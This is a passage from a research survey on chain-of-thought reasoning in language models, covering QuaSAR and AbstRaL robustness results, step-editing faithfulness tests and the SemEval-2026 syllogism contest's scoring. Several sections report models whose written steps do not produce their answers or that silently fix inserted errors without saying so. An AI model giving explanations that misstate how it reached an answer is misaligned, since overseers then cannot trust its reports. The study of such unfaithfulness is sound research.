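| Model and test | Direct answer | CoT | QuaSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, options shuffled | 79.8 → 78.6 (−1.2) | 88.2 → 86.8 (−1.4) | 90.3 → 90.3 (0.0) |
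| GPT-4o, GSM-Symbolic | 94.0 → 89.7 (−4.3) | 95.5 → 90.8 (−4.7) | 96.5 → 95.3 (−1.2) |
| Llama-3-70B, options shuffled | 70.8 → 68.7 (−2.1) | 81.9 → 81.0 (−0.9) | 85.0 → 84.8 (−0.2) |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM-Symbolic | 84.2 → 82.6 (−1.6) | 85.3 → 83.7 (−1.6) | 87.8 → 87.2 (−0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B, options shuffled | 30.2 → 27.0 (−3.2) | 31.6 → 30.4 (−1.2) | 37.6 → 37.3 (−0.3) |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM-Symbolic | 46.7 → 44.9 (−1.8) | 60.2 → 58.4 (−1.8) | 65.3 → 64.8 (−0.5) |

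QuaSAR has the highest accuracy and the smallest drop in all six rows, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The MMLU-Redux test has 1,000 questions, so by the formula above, the standard error is 1.0 point for a score of 88.2% and 1.1 points for a score of 86.8%. The standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 1.1²), or about 1.5 points. The drop with chain-of-thought prompting was 1.4 points, and it would have to exceed about 2.9 points to count as more than chance by the usual 95% standard.

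This calculation may be too strict because it treats the two runs as separate samples, although both used the same questions. A drop of 1.4 points is a net loss of 14 correct answers. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 14 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but a plausible one if 40 went wrong and 26 became right. The published scores would be the same in both cases.

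The paper doesn't give the number of GSM-Symbolic questions. If it was also 1,000, only two drops in the whole table exceed their margins, both for GPT-4o on GSM-Symbolic:

- 4.3 points with direct answers, against a margin of 2.4
- 4.7 points with chain-of-thought prompting, against a margin of 2.2

GPT-4o's score fell 3.5 points less with QuaSAR than with chain-of-thought prompting, and the margin of error for that difference is 2.8 points. So QuaSAR seems to have made GPT-4o more robust to this perturbation. With only 100 questions, though, the margin would be about nine points.

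The perturbation is also unclear. GSM-Symbolic problems have no answer options, so there is no second choice to pick or move. "2nd choice" could mean a second set of variants. The scores before the change may instead be for ordinary GSM8K, since GPT-4o's 94.0% and 96.5% match its GSM8K scores elsewhere in the paper. Neither reading fits well with the earlier results, because Mirzadeh and colleagues found almost no drop for GPT-4o when they changed names and numbers, though they used a different chain-of-thought prompt.

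Three of the differences in the paper don't match its scores, so the table above uses recalculated ones. The paper gives GPT-4o's chain-of-thought drop on shuffled options as 1.2 points instead of 1.4. For Llama-3-70B, it gives 0.9 instead of 2.1 for direct answers on shuffled options, and 0.4 instead of 0.6 for QuaSAR on GSM-Symbolic. The corrections don't change the overall pattern.

The scores for Llama-3-8B are a more serious problem. In the paper's main results, this model gets 60.2% on MMLU-Redux with direct answers and 64.5% with chain-of-thought prompting, about twice the figures in the robustness table. QuaSAR does slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting in the main results but six points better in the robustness table. The robustness figures are much closer to those for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so the rows may have the wrong label. Until someone clears this up,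 the rows are weak evidence about either model.

Even when QuaSAR gets an altered problem right, the symbols may not be the reason. In one GSM-Symbolic problem from the paper's appendix, Yusuf rolls a 20-sided die, and the question is how much more likely he is to roll a number above 5 twice in a row than to roll four even numbers in a row. The answer is 0.75² − 0.5⁴ = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. With both QuaSAR and chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o wrongly counted 14 numbers above 5 instead of 15. With QuaSAR, it wrote the correct formula, which gives 42.75 with the wrong count, but then stated that the result was approximately 50. That matches the expected answer but does not follow from the printed steps. With chain-of-thought prompting, it answered 30, which does not follow from its steps either.

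### Training a model to abstract first

A separate project tested a similar idea with better-documented variants. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained small models to write a general solution to a problem before anything calculates the answer. AbstRaL works in four steps:

1. A larger Llama model replaces the useful numbers in the question with symbols such as in0 and in1.
2. The trained model solves this version in words and symbols. It lists smaller questions, notes which quantities each one needs, and writes a formula for each answer.
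3. A short program extracts the formulas.
4. An equation solver puts the original numbers back in and computes the answer.

Unlike QuaSAR, AbstRaL hides the numbers before the model starts to reason, so the model can't recognise a problem by its numbers. It is also a hybrid, because the model reasons partly in words and a solver does the final calculation.

Gao and colleagues first trained the models on GSM8K solutions that a larger model had rewritten in this form. They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. A model earned one if its formulas led to the right answer. The other depended on how close its formulas were to the expected ones:

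reward = maximum reward × (1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer formula)

The edit distance is the number of symbols to add, delete or replace to turn one formula into the other. In the toy problem, the expected formula could be "in3 − in0 − in1 − in2 = out0", which has nine symbols. A model that left out the stacking rings would write "in3 − in0 − in1 = out0", which is missing two symbols. It would get 1 − 2/9, or 78%, of the maximum for closeness and nothing for the answer. This partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can solve the whole problem.

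The researchers tested the models on GSM-Symbolic and on GSM-Plus, which contains several altered versions of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. These are the results for their weakest and strongest models. "CoT" is a prompt with eight worked examples, and "CoT + RL" is reinforcement learning on ordinary worked solutions.

| Model and method | GSM-Symbolic, original | GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | GSM-Plus, original | GSM-Plus, new numbers | GSM-Plus, irrelevant clause |
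|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, CoT | 38.0% | 34.0% | 42.4% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, CoT + RL | 35.0% | 32.3% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CoT | 95.0% | 87.7% | 91.8% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CoT + RL | 96.0% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 82.3% |

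With AbstRaL, new numbers made almost no difference to either model's accuracy. The larger model was less accurate with AbstRaL than with the chain-of-thought prompt on the original questions, but more accurate on the altered ones, so accuracy and robustness need to be measured separately. Gao and colleagues suggest that the other methods may benefit from the model having seen the original questions in training.

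Irrelevant clauses still lowered scores. The larger model lost about 7 points with AbstRaL and 12 with reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions, although the two final scores were nearly the same.

The solver contributed little to the method's gains. When the models did the work of the other programs themselves, including the final calculation, their accuracy on new names and numbers fell by only 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.2 points for the larger one. Reinforcement learning contributed a lot, since without it both models did worse on these variants than with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

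The result most relevant to partial formalisation comes from models that Gao and colleagues trained to write only formulas, without words. On new names and numbers, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 23.1% for the smaller model and from 90.2% to 69.3% for the larger one. In these small models, a mixture of words and symbols worked much better than symbols alone.

The resistance to irrelevant clauses seems to come mostly from the planning rather than the symbols. When the researchers kept the symbols but removed the list of smaller questions and the notes on which quantities each one needs, the larger model's accuracy on problems with an irrelevant clause fell from 82.3% to 66.8%. Its accuracy on problems with new numbers fell by less than one point.

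This is better evidence than QuaSAR's table that abstraction can make a model more robust to new numbers. But it comes from training models with at most 8 billion parameters, and it doesn't show that a prompt would have the same effect.

### Four kinds of robustness

All these tests measure robustness, but they change different things, and a model can fail them for different reasons.

| What changes | Example | A likely reason for failure |
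|---|---|---|
| Numbers or names | The child has 280 toys instead of 62 | The model remembers the original, or makes mistakes with larger numbers |
| An irrelevant clause | Three of the rings are red | The model assumes that every detail matters |
| Answer order | The right answer moves from (A) to (C) | The model favours a letter or position |
| Believability | The conclusion becomes "some birds are fish" | The model judges the conclusion, not the argument |

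Success on one kind of change does not reliably predict success on others. Llama3-8b-instruct did as well with new names and numbers as on the original questions, but solved fewer than one in five problems when an irrelevant clause was added. Different parts of the AbstRaL method protected against these two changes.

Giving a quantity a symbol doesn't directly affect answer-order bias, such as a preference for option (A). QuaSAR might still help if the model works out its answer before using the options, but QuaSAR's prompt doesn't require this.

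Changing the names in a word problem is also a weak test of content effects, because people have no prior beliefs about how many bouncy balls Sophie or Ana owns. Implausible nouns can hurt performance far more, as they did for two of the models Bansal and colleagues tested on logic problems. It is unclear whether AbstRaL's training would help with such problems, because it replaces numbers but leaves the nouns in place. QuaSAR aims to separate content from logic, but neither of its two robustness tests includes arguments in which belief and logic conflict.

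## Whether the written steps produce the answer

To find out whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers keep the question the same, change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In robustness tests, by contrast, they change the question and check whether the model still gets it right. Hint tests can't establish whether the model uses its reasoning, because they only show whether a chain mentions one known influence.

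### Four ways to edit a chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning of an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions and wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning per question.

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose the right option, 7.2%. The researchers then replaced the sentence before this calculation with one that gave 20% instead of 24%, and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was using the chain.

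Each of the four edits tests a different way in which a chain could be unfaithful.

| Edit | What the researchers look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | The answer stays the same | The model had settled on the answer before it wrote the missing steps |
| Insert a mistake | The answer stays the same | The model may be ignoring the chain |
| Paraphrase the chain | Accuracy falls | The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see |
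| Replace the chain with dots | Accuracy rises above that of a direct answer | The model benefits from extra computation, whatever the text says |

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and rows of dots didn't improve it. Both results suggest that the model benefited from what the chains said. (The first section mentioned later studies in which filler did help.)

The results of the other two edits varied widely between tasks. The last two columns of this table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers could cut the chain or insert a mistake.

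| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Answer changed, chain cut | Answer changed, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On ARC Easy, the model could nearly always answer without reasoning, so it rarely needed the chain. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, which shows that reasoning can affect a model's answer without making it much more accurate.

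How often reasoning changed the answer also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test on addition, the answer changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. A model that can't solve a problem directly has to rely on what it writes, so these results don't mean that small models are more honest.

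If editing the chain changes the answer, this shows that the model used the chain, but not that the chain included everything that influenced the answer. For example, a professor's suggestion could lead a model to write biased steps and follow them to the suggested answer. The chain would pass an editing test because the model used the steps, but it would fail a hint test if the steps didn't mention the suggestion.

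An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. In the Huhulian example, 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the nearest option, its answer would have stayed the same and the test would have counted the chain as ignored. The inserted sentences were not always mistakes, since Lanham and colleagues estimate only that at least 80% were plausible mistakes. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it.

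### Recovering from a mistake without mentioning it

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied what models write when they recover from an error. They collected correct solutions to word problems from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed one number in each, deleted everything after that number and let the same model continue.

In one problem, Josie has 10 acres of vines, each acre produces 5 tons of grapes, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. The researchers changed 5 tons to 7 where the chain of thought repeated the figure. The model continued with "10 acres * 5 tons/acre" and gave the right answer, 100 barrels, without mentioning the 7. In another problem, Terry eats 60 yogurts, which are sold at four for $5. The researchers changed the result of 60 ÷ 4 from 15 to 16. The model extended the number to 16.5 and answered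 $82.50 instead of $75. So the model followed the altered text in Terry's problem but used the question's original figure in Josie's.

The next table shows how often models recovered on GSM8K when the researchers added 1 or 101 to a calculated number. Percentages are of all responses.

| Model | Size of error | Recovered | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
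| GPT-4 | 101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

Three students labelled the recoveries by hand. According to the main text of the paper, a recovery is faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error. Under the labelling rules in the appendix, a recovery also counts as faithful if the model, without comment, redoes the calculation or writes the right number straight after the wrong one. The "unfaithful" column therefore contains only cases where the text doesn't show how the model got back to the right value. The share of recoveries that never mention the mistake may be higher than the share in that column.

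GPT-4 recovered from errors most often when the right number appeared elsewhere in the text. On GSM8K, it recovered from 95% of errors in copied numbers and 79% of errors in new calculations, but only 26% when the wrong result already appeared twice. This fits the idea that models check their reasoning against the question and the earlier steps.

When the researchers added a small sign of error by replacing ten random characters earlier in the chain, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from about 70% to about 99%, and nearly all of these recoveries were unfaithful. Telling the model to notice and fix mistakes raised its faithful recoveries from 3% to 16%.

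Yee and colleagues conclude that models have separate mechanisms for faithful and unfaithful recovery. They say that whatever made one kind more common made the other less common, but in their own results for Llama, larger errors made both more common. The two kinds do respond differently to the same change, but this is only indirect evidence of separate mechanisms.

Any recovery is good for a user who wants the right answer, but a silent recovery is a problem for a user who wants to know where the answer came from, because at least one of the written steps did not lead to it.

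### The same tests in 2026

Researchers still use these edits. *CASE* (2026), a study of training methods for making chains more faithful, combines the cutting and filler tests with two other measures into one score. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues had instead used dots to test whether extra computation alone improved accuracy.

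In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) applied an extreme version of the cutting test to four newer models on 100 GSM8K problems. Each model answered each problem once with reasoning and once with only a number, and the chain counted as faithful if the two answers differed. With one chain per problem, 54% of chains counted as faithful for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

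These scores are weak evidence. A chain would count as faithful even if it turned a right answer into a wrong one, or if the answers differed only because the software misread one. When Mehta generated five chains per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose from 27% to 89%. But the model wrote each chain separately from the same prompt, so writing more of them shouldn't change the share that is faithful. The increase probably comes from the measurement rather than the model.

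Long chains are also difficult to test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single step almost never had a meaningful effect. It attributes this to repetition in reasoning chains, which lets a model recover the information from other steps. A test on a long chain therefore has to change every place where the information appears.

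### Consistent steps that have no effect

A model can write correct steps and a correct answer even if the steps have no effect on the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced this situation deliberately by training very small models on arithmetic. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, much like the hours on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. A typical chain has a question, one step and an answer:

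2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

This chain is consistent, because both the step and the answer are right. To test whether the answer depends on the step, the researchers replace the first number in the step. If the number becomes 30, the chain is

2 × 9 − 19 → 30 − 19 → ?

A model that uses the written step answers 11, while one that works directly from the question answers 96. Without the replacement, both would have written the same correct chain, so checking consistency wouldn't distinguish them.

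Wang and colleagues therefore report two kinds of measure: the share of chains with a wrong step that still end in the right answer, and the share of cases in which a random replacement leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged. Higher values mean less faithful reasoning.

They then put random numbers into some of the questions and steps in the training data, while keeping the final answers correct. When few of the steps were wrong, the models learned to use the steps. When the share of wrong steps passed a threshold, the models switched to working from the question, which now predicted the answer more reliably.

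The switch could also happen during a single training run. In one, the researchers corrupted 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps. The model first learned to use the step, later became very uncertain whenever the question and the step disagreed, and finally ignored the step.

When the training data had no errors, the models learned to work out the answer from the written step, even though working directly from the question would have been just as accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since working from the step takes one operation instead of two. When they made the question harder, the models kept using the step even with more errors in the training data.

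These models are tiny and were not trained on ordinary language, so the thresholds don't carry over to large language models. The result is still a reason to worry about training on QuaSAR solutions. Ranaldi and colleagues removed solutions with wrong answers, but their check may have kept solutions with wrong steps. A small model trained on these would be given right answers after faulty steps, and Wang and colleagues' models learned to ignore the step when trained on that combination. Free-text solutions selected by their answers would carry the same risk.

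### Measuring dependence throughout a chain

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how each step in a real language model's chain depends on the steps before it. A strong language model first marks which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then compare the tested model's predictions when it can see all the earlier steps, only the needed ones, or none of them. This gives two amounts of information, which they combine into a score:

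unfaithfulness = information from other steps ÷ (information from needed steps + information from other steps)

Suppose the needed steps contribute 4 units of information to the prediction of an answer, and the other steps contribute 1. The unfaithfulness of the answer is then 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Adding up the amounts for every step and the answer gives a score for the whole chain.

To check the measure, Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. For Qwen3-30B, the unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the score for the whole chain did not rise. When they secretly supplied an outline of the reasoning instead, the score for the whole chain rose from 17.7% to 18.9%. Both increases were in the expected direction but small.

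Across five models and three datasets, there was no consistent link between how unfaithful a chain was and whether its answer was correct. If we pick one wrong and one right answer by Qwen3-30B on MATH at random, the wrong one has the more unfaithful chain about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no link. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the figure is about 41%, so the right answer more often has the more unfaithful chain. Greater unfaithfulness of the answer itself, however, was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer.

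QuaSAR's main results are about accuracy. If faithfulness and correctness are only loosely related, a more accurate method is not necessarily more faithful.

However, this measure can't replace editing tests, because it detects reliance on the wrong steps better than reliance on no steps. The model is given the question in every comparison, so the score counts only what the steps add to the question. A model that answered from the question alone would show little dependence on any step, so its unfaithfulness score could be low.

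### The die problem

Ranaldi and colleagues' die problem shows why the question of whether the written steps produce the answer arises for QuaSAR. GPT-4o used the correct formula, subtracting the chance of rolling four even numbers in a row from the chance of rolling above 5 twice in a row, but it took the chance of rolling above 5 once to be 14/20 instead of 15/20.

| | With the printed 14/20 | With the correct 15/20 |
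|---|---|---|
| Above 5 twice | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.75² = 0.5625 |
| Four even numbers | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 |
| Difference | 42.75 points | 50 points |

GPT-4o answered 50. The printed steps give 42.75, which doesn't round to 50, so they can't have produced the answer.

The example doesn't show what did produce the answer. GPT-4o may have worked out the correct probability from the question without writing it down, as models did in Yee and colleagues' experiments. It may have seen the problem in training. It may also have made a second mistake that happened to cancel the first, since leaving out the subtraction would give 0.7², or 49%, which is close to 50%. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to rerun the problem with other numbers or edit the chain.

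The symbols made the solution easy to check, but they didn't make it faithful. A reader can put 14/20 into the formula and see that the answer doesn't follow from those steps.

### Faulty steps and right answers

The die problem may be a rare case. The only evidence of how often this happens is the manual check of GPT-4o's QuaSAR solutions described earlier. Ranaldi and colleagues put the total failure rate at 36%, but they also report that GPT-4o with QuaSAR answered 96.5% of GSM-Symbolic problems correctly, and 95.3% after the perturbation.

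The checked problems may have been harder. The paper calls them an "ablation subset" but doesn't say how many there were or how the researchers chose them. If 36% of the solutions failed outright, accuracy on the subset was only 64%.

The other reading is that most faulty solutions still reached the right answer. If 36% of all solutions contained an error and only 4.7% of answers were wrong, at least 87% of the faulty solutions reached the right answer. The 6% error rate for the answering step gives this reading some support. If this means that 6% of the final answers were wrong, accuracy on the subset was 94%, close to the figure for the whole set. But it could also mean that GPT-4o sometimes misreported a result it had calculated correctly.

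Right answers from faulty chains are common in other studies too. For *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026), researchers read free-text chains that had led an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to right answers, and judged 72% of them sound. The figure was 85% for ARGOS, a method that adds background facts to a problem and sometimes uses a solver. The paper calls this measure "faithfulness", but it is a measure of soundness, or whether the reasoning is correct. The two checks also differed, because when the solver gave the answer, the researchers had to check only the facts that the model had added.

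Even if the second reading is right for QuaSAR, not every such chain is unfaithful. In the fog-bank solution, GPT-4o printed a wrong formula but then used the right one in its explanation, so a reader can still see where the answer came from. A table of error rates doesn't separate such cases from ones like the die problem. Ranaldi and colleagues could distinguish them by publishing the checked solutions with their final answers.

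### Easier to correct

Ranaldi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o and three Llama models could correct their own and one another's wrong solutions. This table shows how often they succeeded, averaged over the four models that had written the solutions.

| Model making the correction | Free-text chains | QuaSAR chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 85% |
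| Llama-3-1B | 67% | 76% |

QuaSAR solutions were easier to correct in 13 of the 16 combinations and equally easy in the other three. The weakest model benefited most, perhaps because a list of defined quantities helped it find the errors. But the test used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether a model would notice an error without being told to correct one, or whether it would make correct answers wrong. The two methods also probably failed on different problems, which may not have been equally easy to fix.

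In the printed example, 20 of 220 students like video games, 15 like basketball, and the rest like either baking or reading. The number who like reading is 6 less than three times the number who like basketball, so it is 3 × 15 − 6 = 39. That leaves 220 − 20 − 15 − 39 = 146 for baking.

With QuaSAR, GPT-4o wrote the relation correctly, then subtracted 4 instead of 6 in the explanation and got 41 readers. When asked to correct the solution, it found the wrong 4, replaced it with 6 and got 146. When it tried to correct the free-text chain, it made a new error and got 101.

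The QuaSAR correction identified the wrong 4, which was enough to solve the problem, but it doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's original answer. With 41 readers, the number of bakers would be 185 − 41 = 144, but GPT-4o had answered 143. The test therefore measures how easily a solution can be repaired rather than faithfulness.

### The missing experiment

Ranaldi and colleagues list better faithfulness among QuaSAR's benefits in their conclusion, but they don't test whether changing a written step changes the answer. No later study appears to have run such a test on QuaSAR either. Their ablation removed steps from the prompt, which changes what the model writes but doesn't test how it uses a given chain. A solver pipeline doesn't need a step-editing test for its final step, because the solver works only from the formulas.

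*Breaking the Chain* (2026) has the closest published method. Researchers give the model the original task and a structured block of reasoning that they have altered or corrected, and the model writes only the final verdict, grade or tool call. In some versions, they also warn the model that the block may have been altered and tell it to trust the block over the original text, even against common sense. These versions can show whether a model is able to follow its written steps when told to, but they are less informative about what it normally does.

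A test of QuaSAR could work like this:

1. Choose problems that the model rarely solves without reasoning. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o got 9.9% right with direct answers and 44.6% with QuaSAR. Keep only solutions whose steps are sound.
2. Change one quantity in the abstraction and everywhere it appears in the formalisation. Delete the explanation and the answer, and let the model continue.
3. Work out beforehand which answer the changed steps imply. In a corrected version of the die problem, changing 15/20 to 12/20 should change the answer from 50 to 29.75.
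4. Count how often the model gives the implied answer, how often it returns to the original one, and how often it says that it has found a mistake.
5. Do the same with free-text chains, and with chains that list the same quantities in plain English.

The researchers would also need to rerun some chains unchanged, or with only a symbol renamed, to see how often the answer changes by chance. If answers followed the altered steps more often with QuaSAR than with the plain-English list, the symbols would be making the reasoning more faithful. The model might then recover from its own mistakes less often, which could lower its accuracy.

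For content bias, the test needs arguments instead of word problems. Two valid ones have the same form:

Some fish are penguins. All penguins are birds. Therefore, some birds are fish.

Some pets are dogs. All dogs are mammals. Therefore, some mammals are pets.

In quasi-symbolic form, both arguments become "Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore, some C are A." Changing "all B are C" to "some B are C" in the written formalisation makes both invalid. A model that relies on the symbols should change its verdict to "invalid" equally often for both. If the verdict changed for the fish argument but stayed "valid" for the pet argument, the believability of the conclusion would be overriding the symbols.

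## The 2026 contest on separating validity from plausibility

The canine and penguin arguments come from Task 11 of SemEval, a contest that compared dozens of systems in early 2026. The systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of how believable they were. The organisers came from the universities of Sheffield, Edinburgh, Aberdeen, Rome Tor Vergata and Manchester and from the Idiap research institute. The published QuaSAR paper's three authors were among them.

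The contest had four subtasks:

| Subtask | Language | Irrelevant premises added? | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | Valid or invalid |
| 2 | English | Yes | Valid or invalid, and which premises matter |
| 3 | Twelve languages | No | Valid or invalid |
| 4 | Twelve languages | Yes | Valid or invalid, and which premises matter |

The twelve languages include English, German, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. All 960 training arguments were in English, so teams had to find or make their own examples in the other languages. The test set for subtask 1 had 191 arguments.

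### Three content effects

The contest's measures compare a system's accuracy on four groups of arguments. Below, V and I stand for valid and invalid, and P and U for plausible and unbelievable, so VP is the accuracy on valid, plausible arguments. Vertical bars mean absolute value.

intra-plausibility effect = ½ × (|VP − IP| + |VU − IU|)

cross-plausibility effect = ½ × (|VP − VU| + |IP − IU|)

total content effect = ½ × (intra-plausibility effect + cross-plausibility effect)

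The intra-plausibility effect measures whether a system favours one verdict, such as "invalid". The cross-plausibility effect measures whether believability changes its accuracy.

Akinfaderin and Diallo published the four accuracies for three versions of their system, FregeLogic. In the first, five combinations of a language model and a prompt vote on each argument. In the second, a symbolic solver decides any argument with a 3–2 vote. In the third, the solver decides every argument. The effects in this table are calculated from those accuracies.

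| | Models vote | Solver breaks ties | Solver decides all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible (VP) | 95.9% | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| Valid, unbelievable (VU) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 53.9% |
| Invalid, plausible (IP) | 90.2% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Invalid, unbelievable (IU) | 91.9% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Intra-plausibility effect | 4.9 | 0.7 | 45.4 |
| Cross-plausibility effect | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| **Total content effect** | **2.9** | **1.1** | **23.8** |

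For the vote, the intra-plausibility effect is 4.9, the average of 5.7 (95.9 − 90.2) and 4.1 (96.0 − 91.9). The cross-plausibility effect is 0.9, the average of 0.1 and 1.7. The total effect is the average of the two, 2.9.

Akinfaderin and Diallo report higher totals of 3.39, 2.85 and 26.28. They calculated the effect separately for five parts of the data and averaged the results. In a small group of arguments, chance produces differences in both directions, and ignoring their signs stops them from cancelling out.

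The last column shows that "total content effect" is a misleading name. The solver version has by far the largest value, but believability hardly affected its accuracy. It rejected about half of the valid arguments, whether or not they were believable. The formula in the first section, which compares only arguments of the same validity, gives it a content effect of −2.1 points, slightly in the opposite direction to belief bias.

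The same problem affects FregeLogic's main result. Akinfaderin and Diallo suggest that a 3–2 vote is a sign of content bias, which the solver helps to correct. Using the solver on these votes lowered the total effect, but almost all of the improvement came from more equal accuracy on valid and invalid arguments. By the first section's formula, the content effect fell from only 0.8 points to 0.4.

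### A ranking that turned on single mistakes

SemEval's website describes the ranking as a ratio of accuracy to content effect. The exact formula, which several teams give in their papers, is

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points. For subtasks 2 and 4, the average of accuracy and the F1 score for choosing premises replaces accuracy.

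A system that makes no mistakes scores 100. A system that makes one mistake in 191 items has an accuracy of 99.5%, but its accuracy on the group containing the mistake, which has about 48 items, falls by roughly 2.1 points. That group appears in two of the four differences, so the total content effect is about 1.06 and the score is about 57.7.

This happened in subtask 1. The leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) lists two systems with an accuracy of 99.48%, which means one mistake, and a score of 57.68. The system just above them made four mistakes, for an accuracy of 97.91%, but scored 95.81. Its content effect was 0.02, as it would be with one mistake in each group. A single mistake therefore lowered the score by 42 points, compared with about 4 points for four evenly spread mistakes.

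Kartáč and colleagues criticised the score for this reason. They calculated the total content effect to expect from a system that is equally accurate on all four groups and has no bias at all:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) ÷ (π × *N*))

Here *a* is the system's accuracy as a fraction and *N* is the number of arguments in each group. With *a* = 0.98 and *N* = 48, the result is 2.3, so an unbiased system that is right 98% of the time would typically score about 45. Kartáč and colleagues compared the real submissions to subtask 1 with simulated unbiased systems, and only four submissions had a content effect too large to be due to chance. A bigger test set would help, but even with 1,000 arguments, a single mistake would lower the score by more than 15 points.

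The contest ranked this team's system 19th of 35 on subtask 1, so the team had a reason to dislike the score, but its arithmetic is sound. The formula can also give a system that is no better than chance a higher score than an accurate one. If the groups were of equal size, a system that got exactly half of each group right would have a content effect of 0 and a score of 50, while Kartáč and colleagues' system was right 95.3% of the time and scored 39.1. Accuracy and content effect are therefore more informative separately than combined.

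### Looking up the form

At least nine systems scored 100 on subtask 1. Several reduced each argument to its form and looked the form up in a table, which is possible because syllogisms have few forms. Each of a syllogism's three statements is one of four kinds: all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, or some A are not B. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The category that the premises share can be the subject or the predicate of each premise, which gives four arrangements and 64 × 4 = 256 forms. Only 24 are valid in Aristotle's logic. Of those 24, *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) counts 15 as valid in modern logic, which doesn't assume that every category has members.

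Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, extracted each argument's form with text-matching rules and a language model, then checked whether it was one of the 24 valid forms. Muhamad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument as three standard sentences with letters for the categories. A short program then read the sentences and looked up the form. Both systems got every argument in subtask 1 right.

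In standard form, the canine argument is "Some A are not B. No B are C. Therefore, all A are C." The program finds that the premises share B, notes the position of B in each, and checks whether this pattern of "no", "some … not" and "all" is in a table of valid patterns. It isn't, so the argument is invalid. The penguin argument is valid because its pattern is in the table.

Gemini alone was already right 98.4% of the time, with a total content effect of 2.13. Muhamad and colleagues attribute two of its few mistakes to plausibility bias. The one they print is:

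No bikes are cars. All bikes are vehicles. Therefore, some vehicles are bikes.

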